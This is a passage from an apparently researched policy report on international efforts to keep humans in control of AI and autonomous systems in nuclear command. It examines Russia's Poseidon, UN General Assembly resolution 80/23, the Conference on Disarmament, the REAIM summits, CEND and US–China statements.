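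Russia's Poseidon is the usual example. President Putin presented the underwater vehicle in March 2018 and said that a nuclear reactor would propel it. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 article reporting that Russia wanted 30 of them. The Russian navy has a special submarine, the *Belgorod*, to carry it. In October 2025, Putin announced that the vehicle had run on its reactor in a test.

Less is known about how autonomous it is. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody in Russia could steer it continuously at depth, and it must at least navigate by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the speed in some estimates, it would take more than two days to cross 7,000 kilometres of ocean, and a war could end in that time. Russia has not said whether its officers could call the vehicle back, or whether it could wait near a coast until its own software triggered an attack.

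General Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a December 2024 interview quoted by Su and colleagues that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their "colossal power". Though he did not intend it as one, this is a good argument against an autonomous nuclear torpedo, since it is hard to see how a torpedo alone in the Atlantic would receive that attention.

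Members of the US Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House on 26 April 2023 and in the Senate on 1 May. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have prohibited using government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system".

A funding ban is a clever way to do this, since Congress controls the budget and can question officials about secret programmes that no foreign inspector will see. But an American law would not bind Russia, and the quoted words are mostly about launch. They clearly cover software that fires a missile by itself, but may not cover an uncrewed vehicle that a person has sent out with a nuclear weapon on board.

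Su and colleagues proposed an international ban in October 2025. They wanted states to act before anyone operated such a system, because technology usually develops faster than the rules. They called the ban a possible example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal".

The word "easily" seems optimistic. The same report assumes earlier that blanket bans on military capabilities are unlikely because states want the advantages. Most nuclear-armed states might readily give up autonomous delivery systems because they have few of them. But Russia has spent years on Poseidon, which Putin introduced as an answer to American missile defences, and would probably want something in return.

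### Can anyone define or check such a ban?

The obvious objection is that nuclear missiles are already autonomous in a sense. Once launched, a ballistic missile guides itself for about half an hour, and nobody can recall it. A ban that covered these missiles would amount to nuclear disarmament, so the nuclear-armed states would reject it.

The definition of LAWS would exclude most of them but, as the CCW's scope showed, probably Poseidon as well.

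The draft's limits on duration suggest a better rule. States could ban nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle able to travel or wait for more than, say, twelve hours after release. Ballistic missiles fly for minutes and ordinary cruise missiles for a few hours, so both would stay legal. The rule would ban Poseidon and Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile that, according to Russia's top general, flew for about 15 hours in a test in October 2025. The twelve-hour limit is arbitrary, as are the range limits in older missile treaties. The main drawback is that the two best-known weapons it would ban are both Russian.

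This line would also be easier to verify, because inspectors would not have to examine any software. They would need to establish that a vehicle has no crew, can stay out for a long time and carries a nuclear weapon. The first two are partly visible from its design, its tests and the submarine that carries it. The warhead is harder to confirm, although inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell Soviet missiles apart.

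This is another reason to cover dual-capable platforms, as Su and colleagues suggest. The wider ban would stop a navy from building a "conventional" uncrewed submarine and loading a nuclear warhead during a crisis. It would also save inspectors from having to look for the warhead.

Armed forces would have to give up much more under this version. The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, to be able to fly without a crew. A broad ban might forbid uncrewed conventional missions too, and the United States would be reluctant to give those up in exchange for a ban on a Russian torpedo.

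A compromise could allow uncrewed aircraft and submarines that lack the fittings for a nuclear weapon. This would adapt an old arms control technique. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States altered its B-1B bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine the changes. The technique would work best for large vehicles, which are few and hard to hide. It would work badly for a bomber with a cockpit, because inspectors could not tell from the cockpit whether the bomber would fly with a crew.

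So the objection is serious for aircraft that can fly with or without a crew, but much weaker for long-range nuclear torpedoes. A narrow ban on the torpedoes would leave some loopholes but could still stop other countries from copying Poseidon.

### Moving the LAWS talks out of the CCW

Many governments are tired of the CCW's consensus rule, and the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has given them another place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems.

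The Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 and put the subject on its agenda for the following year (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The second, a year later, set up talks in New York for all states, including those outside the CCW. The committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The third called on the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

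In October 2026, a month before the CCW review conference, 163 states voted for another resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That is a very large majority, but a vote for a resolution commits a government to little. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted only 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, and some of those may not want to negotiate one without the major military powers.

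Nuclear resolutions attract less support than those on LAWS. On 6 November 2025, 156 states backed the LAWS text in committee, but only 115 backed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, with 8 against and 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Stop Killer Robots argues that starting negotiations matters more than where they take place, and that willing states should go ahead without the others. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that discussing LAWS in another forum would be "counterproductive".

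Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to negotiate weapons bans. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban, and they finished it the next year under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. Norway began a similar process after CCW members failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in 2008.

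France and the United Kingdom joined both treaties. The other seven nuclear-armed states joined neither.

The treaties still had some influence on states outside them. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but it used hardly any anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991. However, it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, so members may leave when they feel threatened.

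### Why such a treaty would do less for nuclear risk

A ban on automated nuclear launch would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch only if states with nuclear weapons joined it. If 180 states without nuclear weapons promised never to let a computer launch one, the chance would stay the same. A landmine treaty, by contrast, does some good every time a country joins, whatever the United States or Russia does, because the new member destroys its stockpile and clears its fields, and fewer people lose their legs.

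Stigma would probably be weaker too. Campaigners against landmines could photograph victims and name the manufacturers, but they would have no such pictures of a classifier in a warning centre, and usually nobody outside would know it existed.

A treaty among willing states could still help in a few cases. Denmark is responsible for Greenland, where the United States has an early-warning radar, and a Danish government bound by rules on human control might ask how the United States uses the radar's data. France and Pakistan have supported negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, so a treaty might attract one or two nuclear-armed states, although Pakistan would hesitate to accept limits that India had refused.

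The autonomous weapons debate would contribute most by producing a rule against attacking nuclear forces with autonomous weapons, because states without nuclear weapons can launch such attacks and could give them up. Su and colleagues want uncrewed systems never to target nuclear infrastructure. But the governments that matter most to such a rule may not join. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states among those that abstained on the 2024 UN resolution, and Ukraine has already used AI-guided drones against Russian early-warning radars.

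## The UN General Assembly and the Conference on Disarmament

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2025 a majority adopted the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, also includes all nine, but it decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much a forum's results depend on its membership and how much on its decision rule.

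### Why the Assembly can act but cannot bind

Disarmament proposals start in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat. A draft passes if more states vote for it than against it, not counting abstentions. The Assembly then votes again in plenary. There, the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting for recommendations on peace and security, but most disarmament texts easily exceed that threshold. UN Press reports that the committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025 and took recorded votes on 49 of them. Many of those 49 would have failed under a consensus rule.

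The General Assembly can bind its members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but on peace and security the Charter only lets it make recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of the P5 can veto them, so the UN can impose a rule on nuclear command only if all five allow it.

The nuclear test ban shows that a majority vote can rescue a blocked treaty but cannot guarantee that it enters into force. In August 1996 India blocked the finished treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. That opened the treaty for signature, and 187 states have signed it. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so France and the United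 Kingdom are the only two of the nine nuclear-armed states whose ratifications still stand. The United States told the First Committee that it was not pursuing ratification, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The majority bypassed India's veto but could not make India sign the treaty. The vote still had some value. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since then, and the treaty's monitoring stations are already running.

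### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico introduced the resolution on AI in nuclear command together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states co-sponsored it, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons, and most belong to the 2017 treaty banning them.

Mexico had been consulting other governments since July 2025. It told the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted for the draft but regretted that Mexico had made it so much less ambitious to win agreement, only to see the nuclear-weapon states "turn their back".

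The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly says what it wants:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
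2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this and put it into practice. These should say that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also inform relevant forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, which states should develop in the existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums, each within its own mandate.
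4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The demand in paragraph 1 is broader than any of the pledges on human control because it covers the systems themselves, including early warning. A government could argue that filtering sensor data is not a "critical" action under the French, British and American pledge of 2022, but people would still have to control and oversee the filtering software under paragraph 1.

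How closely they would have to oversee it is unclear, because the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight". An annual inspection might count as oversight. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, or say concretely how the follow-up work should proceed.

The word "initiate" in paragraph 2 also has more than one possible reading. Most governments would probably take it to mean that software must not decide to launch. But a warning computer that raises an alarm starts the few minutes in which a leader has to decide, so in the ordinary sense of the word it has initiated a decision. On that reading, a state could not let software alert its president before an officer had checked the alarm, which would be a safeguard against a case like Petrov's.

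It is also unclear whom paragraph 2 addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the P5, but India describes itself as one, and North Korea says its constitution makes it one. Paragraph 1 avoids the problem because it names no addressee.

Paragraph 3 is the weakest part because it refers the subject back to existing forums under their existing mandates. The CCW's mandate excludes most of the subject, and the president of the NPT review conference dropped human control from the draft five months later.

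### How the nine nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), dates the vote to 31 October, though the Arms Control Association gives 6 November. The plenary voted 118 to 9 in favour on 1 December, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

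Any state may ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, which helps to show what governments object to. The committee held two such votes on this draft. One was on a preamble paragraph about AI's technical weaknesses, such as malfunctions, intrusion and "hallucinations", which are false outputs presented as fact. The other was on the paragraph putting the subject on the next session's agenda. The table shows how the nine voted in committee.

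| State | Paragraph on AI's weaknesses | Agenda for 2026 | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
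| United States | Against | Against | Against |

Argentina and Burundi cast the other two votes against the whole draft. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Pakistan came closest to supporting it, since it accepted the draft's account of AI's risks but not the demands that followed.

The abstentions came largely from allies of the United States, including all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own, Japan and South Korea. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but said it abstained because AI's risks and opportunities need to be balanced. Australia, also a US ally, voted in favour because it thought the text sent an important signal of demand for human control. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the draft as a whole but voted to keep the subject on the agenda, against the wishes of their American, British and French allies.

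### Why states opposed a promise that some had already made

Four of the P5 had pledged human control before the vote, and the Assembly quoted their pledges in the preamble. It attributed the narrow 2024 wording to China and the United States, and the broader wording on "informing and executing" to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had co-authored that text with them. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

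In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, called the NPT the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons. That does not in itself explain a vote against human control, but the differences between the three governments' own pledge and the resolution may. Their pledge is voluntary and covers only actions they consider critical, whereas the resolution covers whole systems and uses the word "demands". They would also have to publish how they put human control into practice, and the Assembly would return to the subject the following year. The three may support human control but not want 190 other governments to define it.

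The United States also asked sponsors of the yearly nuclear resolutions to reintroduce them only every two or three years. It argued that the obstacle to disarmament was China's and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

Russia's explanation went into the AI issue itself and made three points:

- It is "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability.
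- Such talks should be mainly among states that have nuclear weapons, because the subject is extremely sensitive.
- The resolution is premature, because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so anyone could interpret a commitment as they liked.

Russia is right about the definitions, as the readings of "initiate" show. But states can only agree on definitions if they discuss them somewhere, and paragraph 3 calls for such "common understandings". Russia's second point is an argument for the P5 process or a meeting of all nine nuclear-armed states. Yet Russia had been reluctant to negotiate a pledge on human control in the P5 process too, so a smaller forum might not change its position.

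India gave the most useful explanation of the nine. It abstained on the grounds that AI in NC3 needed more discussion and might improve these systems, and that the technology should not be stigmatised. But it also told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a modest commitment, made in one sentence of an explanation of vote, and it does not mention early warning. Still, the vote put India on record even though it abstained, and India could not have been asked for such a commitment in the P5 process or the NPT because it is outside both.

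Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea. But in the same debate, North Korea rejected any attempt by the committee to discuss its possession of nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to welcome questions about how it commands them.

### What has followed so far

Analysts disagree on how much the resolution achieved. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, describes it as creating "a key platform for ongoing multilateral dialogue". Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes it as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Indian assessment seems closer to the text, since the "platform" is an agenda item and Mexico had promised that there would be no new process.

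The agenda item gives any delegation the right to raise the subject in autumn 2026, but it does not oblige anyone to propose a text. No follow-up resolution on AI in nuclear command seems to have been reported by early December, although the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons that autumn.

It is also hard to trace any change in national policy to the resolution. The American, French and Russian reports to the NPT review conference in spring 2026 partly met the request in paragraph 2. But France and the United States were restating existing policy. Russia's statement was newer, but Russia had voted against the resolution.

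### The separate track on military AI

A second set of Assembly resolutions covers military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first in 2024, and the Assembly adopted its successor, resolution 80/58, on the same day as 80/23. Resolution 80/58 had much wider support than 80/23, with a plenary vote of 167 to 5 and 5 abstentions.

The five states that opposed the 2025 text in committee were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for the 2024 text but objected that the new one risked starting down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", the Arms Control Association reports. This was a strong reaction to a text that urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting.

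France and the United Kingdom opposed the nuclear resolution but not this one, so their objection evidently concerned nuclear weapons rather than UN discussion of military AI. Russia opposed both. It had told the committee not to treat nuclear systems in isolation, but it did not support the Assembly's wider discussion either. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since Russia wanted the wider discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states.

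The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 as an "informal exchange", the first UN gathering of its kind on military AI. The UN's disarmament office organised it, and governments and nongovernmental organisations attended. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the United States stayed away, although its recent use of AI was among the subjects. American forces had used the Maven Smart System, a program that helps identify targets, during the air strikes on Iran between February and April.

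Most of the discussion was about conventional operations. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation, and many insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. Klare reports no discussion of how to achieve this in a warning centre.

The conventional part of the exchange may matter more for nuclear risk than it first appears. Participants heard about decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders, and many worried that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement. Such software can influence nuclear decisions where conventional and nuclear networks overlap. Resolution 80/23 covers the software only once it is part of a nuclear command system, but the general track has no such limit.

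The participants did not agree on what to do. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Most participants wanted to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session. Three days on the whole of military AI left little time for nuclear systems, so delegations that want the next round to deal with these systems properly will have to ask for a session on them.

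### The Conference on Disarmament: all nine members and no treaty

The Conference on Disarmament can help show how much it matters that the P5 process and the NPT leave out four nuclear-armed states. All nine nuclear-armed states are full members of the conference with equal rights, whatever their status under the NPT.

The Conference on Disarmament was once productive. Its predecessors in Geneva negotiated the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The conference, in its present form since 1979, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then negotiated the test ban treaty, which India blocked in August 1996. Israel and North Korea had joined two months earlier, so all nine nuclear-armed states have been members for thirty years. The conference has produced no treaty in that time.

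The timing is partly a coincidence. The deadlock has more to do with how the conference works, and neither newcomer caused it. Every year, members must agree by consensus on a programme of work, which sets out what they will negotiate, so a state that dislikes one negotiation can block the whole programme. For years, some members refused to start talks on one subject unless others accepted talks on another, such as weapons in space or nuclear disarmament.

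The main treaty to stall has been a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed on a mandate for these talks in 1995. In May 2009 they adopted a programme of work that included the talks, but Pakistan then prevented the work from starting. India has a larger stock of material it could use in weapons, and Pakistan argues that banning only new production would make this advantage permanent.

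Pakistan is the most persistent objector, but other states also have reservations. Egypt told the First Committee that a treaty must cover existing stocks as well. Cuba said it did not want "another selective non-proliferation treaty", and Israel called the treaty's relevance "questionable". The committee still voted 167 to 2 in 2025 to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda, but even that little opposition can block a proposal in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus.

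In the 2025 debate, Mexico regretted that the conference still could not fulfil its mandate. Delegations could not even agree on how to describe its work. The Assembly's resolution on the conference's annual report went to a vote, with Canada opposed and 22 states abstaining.

### Is full membership the missing ingredient?

The conference's record makes it doubtful that AI rules have stalled mainly because India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are absent from the talks. Under a consensus rule, each new member gains a veto and brings its own disputes. The P5 could negotiate a production ban more easily among themselves than with India and Pakistan, but it would do less good. The same rivalries would complicate a ban on using AI to track mobile launchers.

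The conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same consensus rule, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation either. Relations among the major powers were unusually good then, and both the United States and Russia wanted the treaty and pressed others to accept it. The major powers have no such agreement on AI in nuclear command.

The comparison with fissile material is also limited, because a production ban would make Pakistan give up something it values, while a promise of human control, which it has already endorsed once, would make it give up almost nothing. India stated the same principle in 2025. Wider membership might well help if a human-control declaration were proposed on its own, in a setting where no other subject could delay it. The conference is a bad place for this because its members are used to trading one subject against another.

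Some rules need particular states in the forum, but their membership alone is never enough to produce a rule. A limit on conventional strikes in South Asia would be pointless without India and Pakistan, but a forum that includes them will make progress on the limit only if both want it or at least have no reason to block it.

### Both bodies against the six tests

| Test | General Assembly | Conference on Disarmament |
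|---|---|---|
| Members | All nine and 184 others | All nine and 56 others |
| Mandate | Any question of peace and security | Includes the prevention of nuclear war, but members must agree to negotiate on it |
| Decision rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Secrets | Public debates and votes | Private meetings possible, with 65 states |
| Possible text | Non-binding resolutions; can open a treaty for signature | Treaties |
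| Checking | Can request voluntary reports | None of its own; its treaties can create inspectors |

Both bodies pass the membership test, and neither has the CCW's problem with scope. The conference's standing agenda includes an item on "prevention of nuclear war, including all related matters", which would easily cover AI in early warning. The Assembly can discuss nuclear command systems, drones that hunt missile launchers and cyber attacks on radars.

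The Assembly is about as poor a forum as there can be for discussing secrets. Each delegation had five minutes to explain its votes on the nuclear drafts before the chair cut off the microphone. India used its time on 3 November to cover four resolutions. Five minutes is enough to state a principle, but not to explain how officers check a machine's warning. The conference could do better in theory, since it meets for months and can meet in private, but 65 governments are still too many to discuss weaknesses together.

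The General Assembly adopts resolutions every year, but the states concerned can ignore them. The Conference on Disarmament could write a binding treaty accepted by all nine nuclear-armed states, which no forum examined so far could offer, but it has not managed to start work on one. The Assembly could also call a separate negotiating conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in that conference, and Israel and Pakistan still complained in 2025 that the treaty had been negotiated outside the proper forum.

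Neither body can check compliance itself. The conference has the better record of designing such checks, since it negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, and the test ban treaty, which has a worldwide network of sensors. But both methods depend on physical traces, which software does not leave.

The Assembly's more realistic contribution is to get governments to explain their policies publicly. It could ask the Secretary-General to collect national statements on human control in one report, as it did with views on military AI in general before his report of June 2025. Such a request would need only a majority. The nine nuclear-armed states could decline to answer. If they answered, India's statement that humans will decide would appear beside Russia's "decisive role" and the American promise on "informing" and "executing". Other governments could see where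 the wording differs and which nuclear-armed states had not replied.

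## Voluntary declarations and informal talks: REAIM, the US-led declaration, CEND and US–China

Since 2023, states have also made promises about AI and nuclear weapons outside the treaty bodies and the UN, through a voluntary declaration led by the United States, the REAIM summits on military AI, and meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. States don't have to agree on a mandate first, and a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without stopping others.

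In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States took to the NPT a promise of human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The wording keeps coming up in voluntary declarations and informal talks, and governments have since dropped it, restored it, shortened it and dropped it again.

According to the Arms Control Association, a US commission on AI had already proposed the idea behind it in January 2021, recommending that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission also recommended that the United States hold separate talks with Russia and China on AI's effect on crisis stability.

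### The US-led Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States published a preliminary version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices for other states to endorse. It included the 2022 wording on human control. American officials had removed that wording by November, when the United States opened the declaration for endorsement. Su and colleagues report that the officials explained the removal by saying that consultations with allies had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion".

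This is a little odd, because the two allies with nuclear weapons had helped to write the sentence. The hesitation may have come from allies without nuclear weapons, which might not have wanted to sign a text about "sovereign decisions" to use them because a signature could suggest that those decisions are legitimate. The United States also wanted many signatures, and the nuclear sentence gave governments a reason not to sign a text that was mostly about testing, training and oversight.

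By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the declaration covers military AI in general, Israel could endorse it without saying anything about its own nuclear weapons. That would have been harder if the text had kept the original sentence.

The remaining text still has some bearing on nuclear forces. The endorsing states agreed that senior officials should oversee military AI with serious consequences, and that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither practice exempts nuclear command. But a government can adopt both without considering whether they cover its warning centre, because the text no longer mentions nuclear weapons.

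### The sentence returns in Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The Call to Action did not deal with nuclear weapons.

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and its Blueprint for Action restored the sentence in full, including "informing". More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, among them France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Blueprint also added that the sentence was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which may have helped persuade the states that had been reluctant a year earlier.

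After signing, Pakistan also told the United Nations in a submission that human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons is a principle it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse", the Arms Control Association notes.

China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later President Xi affirmed a narrower promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the word "informing" in the Blueprint, which could restrict AI in early warning. But the Blueprint covers much more than nuclear weapons, and China may have disliked another part of it or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

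### What the 2026 summit adopted

The organisers postponed the third REAIM summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February and produced a document called Pathways to Action.

The document that REAIM published left out the nuclear sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons, although it lists miscalculation, loss of control and escalation among the risks of military AI. An expert commission set up through REAIM had gone much further in September 2025, recommending a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise nuclear use.

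RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to impose conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explanation fits their votes on the 2025 General Assembly resolution, but it fits the history of this sentence less well. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the sentence in Seoul, and all three endorsed the Spanish text without it. The United States repeated most of the sentence's substance in its report to the NPT conference that spring. These governments were evidently willing to accept the promise. Perhaps the drafters removed it hoping to win back China or the Trump administration, or simply to avoid an argument.

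Only 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed the declaration by late February, RSIS reports, and it was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States endorsed. The official list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

The paragraph closest to the missing sentence calls for decision-support software to "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and makes the appropriate level of human involvement depend on the operational context, what the software does, its users' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits. This has the same weakness as "context-appropriate" in the LAWS talks, since a government could cite a lack of time to justify less human checking. The 2022 sentence at least did not make human control depend on the circumstances.

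Other parts of the Spanish text could be useful in a nuclear setting. The endorsing states favour keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and protecting data from deliberate corruption. They also suggest joint table-top exercises and crisis-communication arrangements. Pakistan has endorsed the text but India has not, so it is of little use between the two neighbours with the shortest warning times. Ukraine has also endorsed it, which gives other governments an opening to talk to Ukraine about AI-guided strikes on Russian early-warning radars, although the text contains no rule against such strikes.

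Industry's presence at the summits also has some value. Su and colleagues point out that contractors and subcontractors to nuclear forces will probably adopt AI in their own work. A company could therefore bring a language model into the supply chain for a warning system before diplomats know about it. No other forum examined here includes industry as regularly.

The summits' future is doubtful. RSIS found no sign of a host for a fourth, and thought any further summit should focus on carrying out the existing texts.

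### CEND: nuclear-armed states without an NPT label

The United States began the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) talks during Donald Trump's first term. American officials argued that states would not give up nuclear weapons until the security problems that made them want the weapons had eased, and invited other governments to discuss those problems. More than 40 states attended the first meeting, in Washington in July 2019. India, Israel and Pakistan have participated, but North Korea has not.

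CEND divided its work among three groups. One dealt with the reasons states have for keeping or acquiring nuclear weapons, another with the institutions that support disarmament and non-proliferation, and the third with interim measures to reduce nuclear risk. AI in early warning would fit most easily in the third group, but CEND is not known to have produced a text on AI.

CEND participants sign nothing and do not attend as "nuclear-weapon" or "non-nuclear-weapon" states, so CEND, like the CCW, avoids the problem of status that keeps India, Israel and Pakistan out of the P5 process and the NPT. Because taking part does not confer recognition of nuclear status, other governments have less reason to object to who attends.

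Many non-nuclear states were suspicious of CEND from the start. The NPT already obliges the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, and a discussion of the right environment for it sounded to them like a list of excuses. The United States originally called the project "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament", but changed the name after complaints that disarmament should not have conditions. A CEND session on human control would have to overcome the same suspicion.

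The Biden administration kept the CEND dialogue going. CEND has never published much, and it is uncertain whether it is still meeting at the end of 2026. This uncertainty is a drawback of the format, since a dialogue with no treaty, regular budget or required reports can stop without anyone announcing it.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published almost the same words. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, and they did so in separate press statements, without signing a document.

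The leaders had agreed in California a year earlier to start talks on AI, and officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024. Nuclear talks went worse, with China suspending its arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the leaders met in Lima.

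Before Biden asked Xi for a commitment, his administration had also adopted a stricter policy for the United States. In October 2024, rules accompanying a national security memorandum barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision.

The sentence leaves out more than early warning. Suppose a leader orders in peacetime that missiles should launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory and contact with the capital is lost. A human made that decision, perhaps years before the launch. People could disagree about whether the human still controls it, and the two governments have not stated their views. They also did not say whether software may turn an order into instructions for launch crews, or who should answer if one suspects the other of breaking the promise.

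In a November 2025 white paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, China has since called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Control over systems sounds broader than control over a decision, but China did not list the relevant systems. A commander can also be responsible for a machine's mistake without having had any chance to prevent it.

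### US–China talks under Trump

The US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI in the first year and a half of Trump's second term. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Trump and Xi had prepared the ground at a summit in Beijing in May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the subjects they discussed lightly. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Trump said they had also talked about nuclear arms control, and that he described the conversation as a beginning. Nobody reported that they had connected the two subjects.

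In September, American and Chinese experts whose unofficial talks help inform the official ones warned that if an AI system interfered with one country's nuclear command network, that country's government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. They urged both governments to prepare for this, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports.

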